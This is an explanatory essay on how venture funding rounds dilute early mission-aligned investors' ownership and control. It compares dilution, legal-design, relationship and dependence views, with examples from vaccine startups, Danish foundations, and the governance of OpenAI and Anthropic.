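# Whether mission-aligned early investors keep their influence through later funding rounds

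## How funding rounds divide ownership and control

When a young company needs more money than its founders have, it usually sells shares in a series of sales called funding rounds. Some of the first buyers care about the company's purpose as well as its profits. For example, an investor of this kind might pay $5 million for a fifth of a company founded to make cheap vaccines. Over the next decade, the company might raise $5 billion from pension funds, stock market investors and a couple of large drug makers, none of whom invested for the sake of cheap vaccines. Whether the first investor still has any say in what the company does is a separate question from whether the company still makes cheap vaccines, and much of the confusion on this subject comes from treating the two as one.

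### From the seed round to the stock market

The US securities regulator (SEC, 2024) describes the usual sequence of funding rounds in a glossary for people raising capital. A seed round comes first, typically from friends and family, wealthy individuals ("angels") or small early-stage funds. These backers often lend money that converts into shares at the next round. Series A follows once the company has some customers and evidence that its idea works. Series B pays for growth, and Series C and later rounds often prepare the company for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, usually with a stock market listing.

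In each priced round, the company and its new investors agree on a pre-money valuation, which is what the company is worth before the new money arrives. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation, and the new investors' share is their money divided by that total. If the vaccine company has 8 million shares and a pre-money valuation of $20 million, each share costs $2.50. The investor's $5 million buys 2 million new shares, or 20% of a company now worth $25 million. That share is ordinary, and *Negotiating Your First Term Sheet* (Hron, 2023), a lawyer's guide for founders, quotes the venture investor Caroline Casson advising them to expect to sell about that much in a seed round or Series A.

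When the company next issues shares, the investor still has 2 million of them but the total has grown. This is dilution, and the arithmetic takes one line:

new percentage = old percentage × (pre-money valuation ÷ post-money valuation)

Dilution depends on the company's valuation as much as on the amount raised, so a thousand times the money doesn't mean a thousandth of the ownership. If the company raised the whole $5 billion at once on a pre-money valuation of $95 billion, the investor's stake would fall from 20% to 19%. On a pre-money valuation of $5 billion, it would fall to 10%. Real companies raise the money over many rounds, and each round dilutes the stake left after the previous one.

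Companies also commonly reserve 10–20% of their shares for employees at Series A. Hron warns that new investors often count this reserve in the pre-money valuation, so it dilutes only the existing holders. In Hron's example, a $6 million valuation that includes a 20% reserve values the existing holders' shares at $4.8 million.

### Claims on money and claims on decisions

A share usually carries cash-flow rights, a claim on the company's money, and control rights, a say in its decisions. Plain common stock, the kind founders and employees hold, generally keeps the two in proportion. Venture investors mostly buy preferred stock, which the company pays before common stock in a sale and which carries negotiated rights. The usual early-round deal lets investors choose, in a sale, between getting their original money back and taking what their shares would be worth as common stock.

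When the parties negotiate rights one by one, an investor's share of the returns can differ from its share of control. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) compared venture contracts with the predictions of economic theory, using 213 investments by 14 venture firms in 119 companies. The data are described in *Evidence on the Venture Capitalist Investment Process*, by the same researchers. Kaplan and Strömberg found that the contracts allocated cash-flow rights, votes, board seats and other control rights separately, and made many of them depend on the company's performance. Investors took full control if the company did badly. If it did very well, they kept their cash-flow rights but gave up most of their control.

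This pattern is awkward for a mission-aligned investor, who would have the most control over companies that are failing and the least over those big enough to matter. But the investors in the sample were venture capital firms, which presumably had little reason to fight for control of a company that was already making them a lot of money. The findings are therefore good evidence of how contracts normally divide control, but weaker evidence of what an investor who cared more about control than price could have negotiated.

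Shares can also carry voting power but almost no claim on profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers for the AI company Anthropic, describes one such class of shares at the company, which lets trustees elect directors.

One term needs a warning. "Anti-dilution protection" does not preserve an investor's percentage in an ordinary round. It applies when the company later sells shares for less than the investor paid, and it works by changing the rate at which preferred shares convert into common ones. The standard formula is

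CP2 = CP1 × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

where CP1 and CP2 are the conversion prices before and after, A is the number of shares already outstanding, B is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and C is the number the company actually issues. Suppose the vaccine company stumbles and sells 5 million shares at $1. Then A is 10 million, B is 2 million and C is 5 million, so the conversion price falls from $2.50 to $2.00. The investor's 2 million preferred shares now convert into 2.5 million common shares, about 16% of the company instead of 13%. Preferred shares normally vote as if they had already converted, so the investor's votes get the same lift. In a company whose price only rises, the clause does nothing.

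### The channels of influence

An early investor may hold votes, a board seat (or the right to send an observer), vetoes over listed decisions, information rights, and personal access to the founders, and may have helped write the first charter. Each new issue of shares reduces the investor's percentage of the votes, even if no one set out to reduce it. Most of the other forms of influence remain intact until the parties renegotiate them, the investor sells, or the company goes public.

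Most American venture lawyers base funding contracts on the model documents of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), an industry body. Under those terms, preferred shareholders vote alongside common shareholders on most matters, so an investor diluted from 20% to 5% of the shares also goes from 20% of the votes to 5%. Investors can protect their stake with a pro rata right, which lets them buy enough of each new round to keep their percentage. The NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) requires the company to notify its larger investors of a planned share issue and gives each of them 20 days to claim its portion at the new price.

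Keeping a fifth of the vaccine company while it raises $5 billion would cost another $1 billion, two hundred times the original investment. An investor could also lose the right to buy in, because holders of a majority of the larger investors' shares can waive it for all of them. The NVCA drafters acknowledge in a footnote that investors who vote for the waiver may still buy into the round themselves, and they offer an optional clause that gives the others a partial right to join.

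A board seat still carries a full vote after the investor's shareholding is diluted. But seed investors often get no seat, as Hron points out, and each vote counts for less as later investors add seats. The model term sheet for a Series A round provides for five directors: one for the lead investor, one for the other investors, one for the common stockholders, the chief executive, and an outsider acceptable to the rest. A director also owes duties to the company and can't lawfully act only for the investor who chose them. A board observer attends meetings and reads the papers but has no vote, and the company may exclude the observer to protect trade secrets or avoid a conflict of interest. The observer right lasts while the investor holds a minimum number of shares. Because that minimum isn't a percentage, the investor can lose the right by selling shares but not through dilution.

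Vetoes, also called protective provisions, are the most powerful right on paper. Preferred holders can typically block a sale of the company, a change to its charter, or the creation of new shares that rank equal to or above their own. The veto over new shares matters most here because it gives early investors leverage when the company raises its next round. However, the veto belongs to the class of shares, not to any one holder. In Hron's example, two lead investors hold 35% and 45% of the preferred stock, and a 67% approval threshold lets either of them block a decision. An investor with 10% could not block it alone. If later series vote together with the earlier ones, the first investor's percentage of the class also shrinks with each round.

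The standard vetoes also protect investors' money more than a company's mission. Nothing on the model list refers to the mission, so an investor who wants a veto over it has to ask for one. The closest item, changing the company's principal business, is on an optional list of decisions that need the approval of a director the investors elected.

Information rights give larger investors regular financial statements and a budget. Smaller holders get less information. Under the NVCA form, they waive their statutory right to inspect the company's books until the IPO, and in return can request the share counts they need to calculate their percentage ownership.

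An early investor's contractual rights can be renegotiated without its consent. Each new round normally replaces the existing investors' agreement, and a set majority of holders can accept the replacement for everyone. Under the NVCA form, a change must treat all investors in the same way, and no one can alter a clause that names a particular investor without that investor's consent. An early investor who expects its stake to become small therefore has good reason to be named in the clauses it wants to keep.

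Going public ends most of these rights at once. Information, observer and pro rata rights lapse immediately before the IPO, and the law firm Nixon Peabody describes the rights in the agreement as transitional. Preferred stock converts automatically into common stock if the offering meets agreed conditions, which ends the class's vetoes and its right to elect directors. A sale of the company has a similar effect, and a "drag-along" clause can require reluctant shareholders to vote for the sale. An investor can also leave early by selling its existing shares to someone else in a secondary sale, which brings the company no money.

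Some funds get a letter entitling them to meet and advise management, but a founder's habit of calling their first backer before a hard decision doesn't depend on any document. Issuing new shares doesn't reduce this informal access, but it ends when the founder leaves or stops calling, and outsiders can rarely measure it.

A company's first charter may have the longest-lasting effect. It creates the company in law and sets the rights of each class of shares, and the law firm Gesmer Updegrove considers it the most important venture document. People present at the start can help decide whether it names a public purpose, whether some shares carry extra votes, and who elects the directors. These terms can stay in force after whoever proposed them no longer holds shares. But they can change, because a company amends and restates its charter just before a venture investment closes, as Built In's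 *Founders' Cheatsheet* explains. Early terms can still influence later ones. Hron expects the first professional round to set the starting point for bargaining in later rounds.

### Kinds of investor and kinds of company

**Mission-aligned investors** would accept a lower return to advance the company's stated social purpose. They may be philanthropists, foundations or ordinary investment funds. The term excludes investors who back the mission because they think it's the most profitable strategy, though nobody can tell the two kinds of investor apart until the mission conflicts with profit.

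**Strategic investors** are companies that invest for business reasons besides financial return, such as winning a customer for their chips or cloud service. They may also compete with the company they fund. The NVCA advises caution in that case, and suggests considering extra limits when a strategic investor wants a board observer.

**Dual-class shares** give some holders more votes than others for the same or a smaller economic stake. The law firm Freshfields (2026) found them in ten (12%) of the private-equity-backed IPOs it surveyed. Founders led nine of those ten companies, which suggests that these shares more often protect founders than early outside investors.

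**Public benefit corporations** are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose named in the charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, shareholders can sue to enforce that balance only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. An early investor diluted below 2% therefore can't sue alone unless the company is listed and the investor's shares are worth at least $2 million.

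Under **foundation ownership**, a business is controlled by a foundation or trust that has a purpose and no private owners. The foundation or trust can keep control without owning most of the economic value, so new investors may supply nearly all the money without gaining the power to choose the board.

### Whose influence, and which mission

An early investor still has influence if their wishes can sometimes change what the company decides. Owning shares doesn't prove this, nor does holding a board seat if the other directors always outvote them. Similarly, a mission written into the charter doesn't prove that the company still follows it. The mission survives if the company gives up some profit for its stated purpose when the two conflict.

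An early investor's influence can last without the company's mission, and the mission can last without the influence. The vaccine company's first investor might sell every share while the founder goes on pricing vaccines at cost. Or the investor might keep a board seat and the founder's trust, notice that the stake is now worth a billion dollars, and start arguing for higher prices. In that case, the investor's lasting influence has helped end the mission. Companies where both survived are harder to learn from than they look, because the founder might have kept to the mission without the investor's influence.

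There are four main views of what usually happens to early investors' influence. The dilution view is that control follows money, so early investors lose influence as their share of the votes shrinks, and the mission weakens as a result. The legal-design view is that founders and early backers can use share classes, trusts and charters to preserve the mission regardless of who funds later growth. The relationship view is that trust, shared beliefs and early choices about people keep the first backers influential long after their stake has become trivial. The dependence view is that power goes to whoever the company can't do without, including suppliers and employees who may have few or no votes.

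## The views that put shareholder votes first

Whoever elects the board ultimately decides what a company does, according to both the dilution view and the legal-design view. The two views differ on whether the people who put in most of the money must end up with most of the votes.

### How shareholders can sell off a mission they support

Plenty of people who buy shares also care about pollution or the price of vaccines, so selling shares to them might not change much. This weakens the simplest argument for the dilution view, which is that later investors care less about the mission. But in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) describe how a company can lose its mission even when most of its shareholders want to keep it, which they call amoral drift.

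Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make money and leave ethical questions to individuals and governments. The economists Hart and Zingales reply that a company can often avoid doing harm more cheaply than anyone else can undo it. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass killings might do more good by stopping the sales than by taking the profit and spending it on gun control.

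Their model depends on the assumption that people take a company's harm into account only if they feel responsible for it, and then only in proportion to the share of the company they own. Someone might therefore pay full price for shares in a polluter and still vote to stop the pollution.

Suppose a company is worth 100 if it runs cleanly and 110 if it pollutes, and the pollution does 30 of harm to people who own none of its shares. Its owners give harm they cause a weight of one half, so they treat 30 of harm as a cost of 15. They prefer the clean company if

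clean value > dirty value − (weight × harm)

The right-hand side is 110 − 15 = 95, so a sole owner keeps the company clean and gives up the extra 10. An owner with any weight above one third would do the same.

In a second case, 100 people own one share each, and all have the same conscience as the sole owner. A bidder who cares only about money offers 1.05 for each share, which is worth 1.00 while the company stays clean. The bidder will buy however many shares people offer, and plans to force out the remaining holders at 1.02 after taking control. A holder who expects the bid to fail does best by selling at 1.05 and buying a share back at 1.00. A holder who expects it to succeed also does best by selling, because keeping the share would bring only 1.02.

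Conscience barely affects the decision. Each holder's portion of the weighted harm is 0.15, but holders feel responsible only if their own sale decides the outcome. If the chance of that is one in 1,000, the 0.15 falls to 0.00015. Even a holder who felt responsible for all of the company's pollution would count only 15 ÷ 1,000, or 0.015, which is less than the 0.05 gained by selling. So everyone sells, and the bidder pays 105 for a company that will be worth 110.

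The same 100 people would have kept the company clean if someone had asked them to vote on it.

| Decision | Gain from polluting | Harm as the owner weighs it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sole owner decides how to run the company | 10 | 15 | Clean |
| One of 100 holders votes on how to run it | 0.10 | 0.15 | Clean |
| One of 100 holders gets an offer of 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.00015 | Sells |

A vote has an effect only if it decides the outcome, so shareholders may as well vote as if theirs will decide it. A sale earns the holder 0.05 whether or not it decides the outcome.

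Buyers with better intentions can't easily reverse the process. They would have to pay 110 for the polluting company and then run it as a clean one worth 100. In the model, they would lose 10 and get no satisfaction from the harm they had prevented.

Hart and Zingales admit that readers could question these assumptions, and they try two others. If people also feel guilty about harm they fail to prevent, some would buy a polluter to clean it up, but in this example only if they already owned more than two thirds of it. If people act only on rules they would want everyone to follow, they refuse the bidder's offer of 1.05 and amoral drift disappears. Hart and Zingales point out that this assumption would also eliminate most of the problems economists study, including free riding and the sale of overpriced used cars.

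### What carries over to a private company

Hart and Zingales concede that American law already blocks much of this route. Delaware courts make it difficult for a bidder to force out the remaining holders at a much lower price. Many companies can also use a "poison pill", which in effect requires a hostile bidder to win a shareholder vote first. A weaker drift remains, caused by directors and fund managers who believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value.

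The model fits private funding rounds even less well. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that Hart and Zingales had in mind a founder taking a company public. In a private company, the large investors know that their votes count, and preferred shareholders, voting as a class, can usually block a sale.

The more plausible danger in a private round is a change in who votes. Suppose investors with a weight of one half hold 60% of the example company's votes, and the other holders care only about money. The company then issues new shares to more people who care only about money, and these shares make up a third of the new total. The first group falls to 40% and loses the next vote on pollution, even though no one has changed their mind and the early investors still have a large stake. A mission could therefore survive several rounds and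 then fail in the one that leaves its supporters without a majority.

This version only works if later investors care less about the mission, which Hart and Zingales don't assume. They think many shareholders would give up some profit if asked. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, describes a sharp rise in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, sometimes for measures that may lower a company's market value. On their account, then, new investment threatens a mission most when shareholders don't get to vote on the mission.

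Competition can also change how shareholders vote. In Hart and Zingales's simplest model, falling prices can shrink the profit from polluting, so shareholders give up less money by voting against it. But if a company has one dirty rival, staying clean may mean losing the market to that rival, which may then do more harm than the company would have done. A shareholder who cares a great deal about the harm might then vote to pollute. Hart and Zingales leave open whether that would be right.

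### Why growth can undo a mission

The legal scholar Emilie Aguirre has studied companies closer to the ones that raise venture money. *Beyond Profit* (Aguirre 2021) covers companies that sometimes choose their social purpose over profit when the two conflict. Aguirre argues that they tend to lose that purpose as they grow. To grow, they can list on the stock market, sell themselves to a larger company or stay private.

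Founders who list or sell their company often lose the votes that elect the board, and the board chooses the chief executive. Aguirre's main example is Etsy, an online marketplace for homemade goods. Before its 2015 listing, Etsy tried to protect its purpose by marketing shares to its sellers and to a small group of institutions. Activist investors bought shares anyway and got new directors elected, and within about two years Etsy had a new chief executive focused on profit.

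Aguirre describes a second loss of control, unrelated to votes, that can happen even if the founders never sell a share. As a company grows, its founders stop choosing each employee and supplier themselves, and the habits that sustained the mission can fade. If Aguirre is right, some of the decline that people blame on later investors would have happened without them.

Venture funds add pressure well before a company lists. They usually have to return their investors' money within seven to ten years, and Aguirre cites an estimate that about 6% of startups produce around 60% of the returns. A fund therefore needs its best companies to list or sell soon.

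Choosing sympathetic investors may not solve this. The startup Buffer picked a like-minded venture firm in 2014 and still felt it was losing its values, so it later spent $3.3 million buying out its venture investors. Aguirre's *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital* (2025) reports the same push towards rapid growth and exit even among funds that call themselves impact investors. A fund that has promised its backers their money back by a certain date can't wait indefinitely for an exit, whatever its managers believe, so even an early mission-aligned investor may press for the sale that ends the mission.

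Aguirre's evidence for the 2021 argument comes from more than fifty interviews at fourteen companies. The interviews are good evidence of how the pressure works, but they can't be used to estimate how often companies give in to it. As Aguirre notes, no one keeps a list of purpose-driven companies that have gone public or sold themselves.

Aguirre argues that American business law gives companies no reliable way to bind themselves, not that financial interests always prevail. Aguirre proposes two rules that public benefit corporations couldn't waive once they list, get acquired or pass a certain size: a group of non-shareholders would choose half the directors, and much of executives' pay would depend on social targets. This proposal is close to the legal-design view.

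### Deciding who votes before the money arrives

Hart and Zingales discuss ways a founder could protect a clean company and have doubts about most of them. The founder can stagger board elections, so that a new owner can't replace every director at once. The founder can also keep shares with extra votes, but dual-class companies have their own governance problems. Writing the mission into the charter is difficult because no one can foresee all the decisions it should cover. Courts also rarely second-guess business decisions, even when shareholders accuse directors of neglecting profit, and Hart and Zingales expect suing over a neglected mission to be harder.

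Those who put shareholder votes first have similar doubts about benefit corporations. *A Strong First Step* (2026) is more favorable, judging the benefit charter excellent for reinforcing a purpose but imperfect for enforcing one. On that reading, the charter helps a board that already believes in the mission but does little to restrain one that doesn't.

A founder could also appoint a board of like-minded people and let them choose their successors. Hart and Zingales think this usually works in charitable foundations, where directors mostly decide what to support and shared taste matters more than competence. In a business, this arrangement also protects managers who are bad at their jobs. Hart and Zingales see more promise in a hybrid, in which the founder gives a large block of shares in an ordinary company to a foundation with a like-minded board. Their example is the Danish brewer Carlsberg.

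*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) describes founders who give a controlling stake in their firms to a foundation near the end of their working lives. Under Danish law, they can't take it back. They choose the foundation's first board, which then generally elects its own successors. The directors receive fixed pay and no stock options.

The reasoning comes from a theory of why nonprofits exist. When customers can't judge what they're buying, they may prefer a seller whose managers can't pocket the profits, because those managers gain less by cheating them. Buyers of beer and hearing aids don't especially need that protection, but Hansmann and Thomsen argue that the founders of the companies selling them do, because founders want the company to carry on as they would have run it and can't check on anyone after they die.

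This is the best evidence that control can outlast both the founder and the founder's wealth, but a company with a social mission and a need for billions differs from these firms in two ways. First, these founders often wanted to preserve the company itself. The Hempel Foundation's charter, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, puts the continuation of the business first and provides for supporting charitable causes out of the profits once that is secure. Second, founders made these gifts late in life, and Hansmann and Thomsen note that foundation-owned companies have limited ability to raise new equity. An American founder would also face a 1969 tax law that bars private foundations from owning more than 20% of the voting shares in a business.

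Anthropic, a young company that expected to need far more money, tried to get a similar result. Its first outside investment documents, in 2021, provided for an early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it created the trust's special shares when it closed its Series C round. Anthropic explained in 2023 that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of an ordinary company, and that becoming a public benefit corporation lets directors consider other people's interests without making them accountable to those people. The company therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company who would eventually elect most of the board.

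Anthropic also argued that the need for such a body depends on how much harm a company can do to people who never deal with it. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public can't bargain for better terms. Anthropic expected the trustees to deal with rare, extreme cases rather than everyday business, for example by making sure executives had reason to check new models for catastrophic risks before racing to release them.

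### Why an investor would accept weak votes

Bargaining power may explain why investors who want a return put in billions without getting control, even if control is valuable. When many investors want shares in the same company, the founders can offer shares with few votes and still sell them all. Kaplan and Strömberg's finding that venture investors gave up most of their control in companies that did very well fits this explanation. The explanation also limits how widely the legal-design view applies, since the founders who most need protection may be the least able to insist on it. Aguirre expects dual-class shares to put off investors unless the company is already extremely valuable.

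Investors may also gain from a promise that limits their own power. The vaccine company's customers may pay more for products they can't test if they believe that no one can order the company to cut corners. Aguirre cites research in which employees accepted lower pay for meaningful work, and describes a €2 billion loan on which the food company Danone got better terms because of its social commitments. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) argues more generally that nonprofit control can create value, and that shareholder control isn't the only way to keep an organization efficient. But customers and staff should trust only a promise that investors can't easily cancel, so investors who want these benefits have to accept real limits on their power.

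A lower price could explain why new investors accept a mission, even if they feel no goodwill toward it. In Hart and Zingales's model, investors who know a company will stay clean pay 100 for it instead of 110, and earn a normal return. If the company needs to raise 25, new investors would want 25% of a company worth 100 after the round, but only about 23% of one worth 110. The existing holders pay for the mission through that extra dilution, which mission-aligned investors are by definition willing to accept. But the lower price compensates new investors only for the mission as they understand it when they buy. If abandoning the mission later becomes more profitable, they gain more by removing whatever protects it.

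Some investors may back a company because they like its mission. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, find that public benefit corporations raise venture money at twice the rate of ordinary corporations. Venture firms invest more in them after raising impact-oriented funds and less after state laws discourage social investing, so investors' preferences seem to explain part of the difference. Founders who choose the benefit form may also differ in other ways, so adopting it probably wouldn't double another company's chances of raising venture money.

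### Where the design could fail

Taking power away from shareholders means giving it to someone else, who then needs oversight. In Denmark, hardly anyone oversees the foundations that control companies. The regulator can step in if a foundation breaks the law or its charter, but not if it manages its company badly, and private parties generally can't sue. Hansmann and Thomsen report that these companies are about as profitable as others, although standard economic theory predicts that they would do poorly.

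Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that the directors come to see themselves as stand-ins for the founder. Their data are also consistent with another explanation, that a board at some distance from the managers makes more objective decisions. They measured the companies' financial performance, so their results wouldn't show whether a board that managed profits well had neglected a social mission.

Morley and colleagues say that Anthropic itself can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that stockholders might well sue trustees who damaged the company, but would have little reason to sue trustees who stood by while it did something profitable and unsafe. Morley and colleagues value the trustees' one-year terms because the other trustees regularly reassess each member. But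 short terms may keep trustees from developing the sense of ownership that Hansmann and Thomsen think makes foundation directors effective.

A design also protects a mission only as long as no one can change it. Danish founders give up their shares for good. Anthropic's 2023 design allowed the trust to be amended in several ways, most of which needed the trustees' consent. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without it, and the required supermajority was to grow as the trustees gained power. Anthropic defended this by saying that the trust was an experiment and that people rarely get such things right the first time. That seems reasonable, since a permanent mistake could also harm the mission. But each new funding round changes who the stockholders are, and enough of them together could still overrule the trustees.

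Ordinary charter promises are weaker. Aguirre points out that a buyer who owns every share can rewrite the charter alone. In a listed company, only the directors can propose a charter amendment, so a promise may not last long after its supporters lose control of the board.

Founders can also describe an arrangement as protection for the mission when it mainly protects their own jobs. Unlike the Danish founders, who gave control away, a founder with high-vote shares keeps it, and the company depends on that person's beliefs for as long as they hold the shares. Hansmann and Thomsen note that outside Denmark even foundations have often served to entrench managers, most conspicuously in the Netherlands. Anthropic's trust is somewhere between these arrangements, since the company's board chose the first trustees, and later trustees choose their own successors but must consult the directors and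 chief executive.

Who receives the votes matters a great deal to early investors. Aguirre objects that dual-class shares take power from every ordinary shareholder, including those who care about the mission. A mission-aligned investor who supports high-vote shares for a trusted founder may help the mission, but will have less say if the founder's views change.

### What each view predicts

If the dilution view is right, a change in who elects the board should usually come before a change in the mission, often with a new chief executive in between. Listing the company on a stock market or selling it should damage the mission more than private rounds that leave the same people in charge. A mission should sometimes fail soon after its supporters lose their majority, even if they still own a lot of shares. It should be rare for investors to buy a company to restore its lost mission, because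 they would have to pay for profits they planned to give up.

The legal-design view predicts that two companies whose founders and early investors are equally diluted will behave differently if different people elect their directors. A company whose trustees can replace the board should give up profits that a company with only a mission statement would take. This can be tested only in years when the mission and profit conflict. The clearest evidence against the view would be investors amending these arrangements once they reduce profits, or trustees who have the votes but don't use them.

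According to both views, an early investor's ordinary votes count for less after each large round. On the legal-design view, the investor's best chance to affect later decisions is to help choose who gets the protected votes, possibly years before anyone knows what those decisions will be.

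## The views that put other kinds of influence first

According to the dependence view, the real power lies with whoever could stop the company's work by leaving. Trustees who control a board can dismiss a chief executive, but they can't make engineers stay or make a cloud company keep supplying servers, so they may be unable to use their votes. According to the relationship view, early investors also have influence through the people and plans they helped choose. Some mission-aligned investors argue that their money was worth investing even if their influence didn't last.

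### How pressure for profit can return

Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita was the first to apply Hart and Zingales's idea of amoral drift to AI companies, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). He was responding to events at OpenAI, where staff and investors had just pressured the nonprofit board into reinstating Sam Altman, the chief executive it had dismissed. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes his view that a watertight defense against drift may be possible, but "no corporate planner has come up with one".

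Matteo Gatti's 2024 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, explains the reasoning. Microsoft had no formal say over OpenAI, but it could offer jobs to Altman and his colleagues, which Tallarita likens to buying the company without paying its shareholders. A company's charter doesn't bind its employees, who can take what they know to an employer with no such charter. Even a perfect legal ban on pursuing profit might not help, because investors would prefer rivals that could still pursue it.

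*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* develops this into a general argument about suppliers and employees. It rests on five premises:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to resist pressure from shareholders.
2. Both companies depend unusually heavily on skilled researchers and computing power, and both resources are scarce.
3. Startups have little cash and banks rarely lend to them, so they pay the people and companies that provide these resources partly in shares or other claims on future profits.
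4. Such claims change what the recipients want. An employee on a salary, or a supplier waiting for payment, prefers a stable company. Someone with a large stake in future profits may prefer a riskier strategy with a bigger possible gain.
5. These people and companies can do far more damage by leaving than an ordinary shareholder can do by selling.

If all five hold, pressure for profit returns through people the legal structure does not restrain. The chapter calls them superstakeholders, meaning suppliers or employees with a large stake in a company's future profits and the means to press for them.

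The premise about pay has good support. When OpenAI's employees sold shares to the venture firm Thrive Capital in early 2024, the price valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so their stakes had nearly tripled in value. Most employees also have a reason to dislike risk, because they could lose their jobs if a risky decision goes badly, but skilled AI developers could easily find other work. The claim that superstakeholders use their power mainly to increase profits is harder to show, and the chapter describes its account of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation.

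### When trustees give in for good reasons

The legal scholar Gad Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, shows that trustees can yield to this kind of pressure without being greedy or careless. In one example, trustees who care only about society's interests control a startup with a single product. A safety feature would add 10 to the product's value to society but make it somewhat less profitable. The startup is almost out of cash, and its only investor threatens to let it close unless it releases the product at once. Closing is worth 0 to society.

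| Value without the feature | Value with it | Trustees' choice if funding is secure | Trustees' choice under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release | No release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature | Release without it | 10 |

In the last row, the trustees hold every vote and want only what is best for society, yet they release the less safe product because otherwise there would be no product. Weiss concludes that only people determined to minimize risk above all else would not give in to the threat, and that such people would also deny society some useful products.

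The investor also loses money if the company closes, which limits the threat. In the middle row, the trustees would rather close the company than release a harmful product, so an investor who knew this would gain nothing by threatening them. The threat is most effective against trustees who have something worth releasing. Its effect also depends on whether the trustees believe the investor can bear the company's failure better than they can, and an investor with stakes in a hundred other companies usually can.

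Venture firms can apply pressure because they provide money one round at a time, and if an existing investor declines to join the next round, others may stay away. Large technology companies provide computing power and training data as well as money. Founders can threaten to leave with their expertise and contacts. Trustees also rely on founders for information, since even an expert outsider knows less about a new product than the people who spent years building it. Weiss points out that trustees might wrongly block a safe product because they suspect the founders' motives.

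### Whether paying in cash would help

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* bases its remedies on the premise that a stake in profits makes suppliers and staff a threat. For example, a lab could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if it doesn't. However, someone has to measure safety, and these awards usually cover three years, while some harms might take decades to appear.

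A lab could instead pay suppliers and staff with cash borrowed from people who care about its mission. One proposed bond requires no repayment if the company meets its social goals. Another, called FLY paper (flexible low-yield paper), is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute the stakes of those who had pressed them to do so. FLY paper might suit a mission-aligned investor better than ordinary shares, because the investor's stake would grow when the mission was in trouble. According to the chapter, there are probably too few such investors, since a private startup can't sell bonds to the general public.

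A supplier paid in cash rather than shares would still have other reasons to want a lab to grow quickly. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture units, the arms through which large companies invest in startups. Only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims, such as early access to technology or new demand for the parent company's products. A cloud company that owns no shares in a lab still earns more when the lab buys more computing power.

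A limit on investors' returns has the same weakness. When OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped returns at up to 100 times the money invested. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, that would have allowed Microsoft $1.3 trillion on its $13 billion investment. The cap also doesn't limit what an investor earns as a supplier. So for cloud and chip companies, the stake in profits may add little to a motive they already have. It probably matters more for employees, most of whom have no other business with the company.

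### Rival suppliers and loyal staff

A supplier's threat to leave is weak if a competitor is ready to take its place. Google and Amazon have both invested heavily in Anthropic, and each would presumably welcome business that the other lost. Suppliers also need the labs, because a company whose shareholders expect it to have a strong AI partner can't casually abandon one. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that Microsoft's share price fell on news of Altman's dismissal, and that Samsung lost more than $120 billion in market value as investors worried that it was losing the AI race.

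Competition among suppliers protects a lab better against one supplier's special demands than against demands they all share. If Google asked Anthropic to drop a safety test, Anthropic could turn to Amazon. If both companies want it to use more computing power every year, switching between them won't help. Switching can also be slow, and a lab might not survive the wait. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would practically stop if Microsoft cut off its servers.

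Employees may care about the mission more than investors do. *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (Semafor, 2023) cites people familiar with Anthropic's founding who said its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it wasn't focused enough on safety. One employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 has publicly listed some conditions for quitting, including a serious breach of the company's safety policy or the abolition of its trust without a good replacement. They had also resolved in advance not to treat pay as a reason to stay. If enough colleagues made similar commitments, executives who wanted to abandon the mission would risk losing the people who build the product.

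Weiss similarly argues that founders could put a startup at risk by threatening to leave over safety, just as an investor could by withholding money. A startup's dependence on founders or investors lets them put pressure on it, but doesn't determine what they will ask for.

The OpenAI dispute is hard to interpret. Employees who threatened to quit unless Altman returned may have been protecting the value of their shares, but they may also have trusted him or believed that the mission would fail without him. Any of these motives would have led them to make the same threat, so although it is good evidence that staff have power, it is poor evidence of what they want. A better test would be a decision that clearly made employees richer at the mission's expense, or the reverse.

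Recruitment could strengthen or weaken a cautious company's commitment to its mission. People who doubt the warnings about AI may choose less cautious companies that pay more, which would leave the cautious ones with more committed staff. But Aguirre's argument suggests that growth can weaken that commitment if staff who joined for the mission are far outnumbered by those who joined because it was their best offer.

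### Jaan Tallinn's case for investing

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, including the AI labs DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Semafor. He regards AI as a threat, but told Semafor that he invested to "displace money that doesn't care". If a lab is going to sell a fifth of its shares anyway, an investor who worries about safety can at least keep those shares from going to someone indifferent to it.

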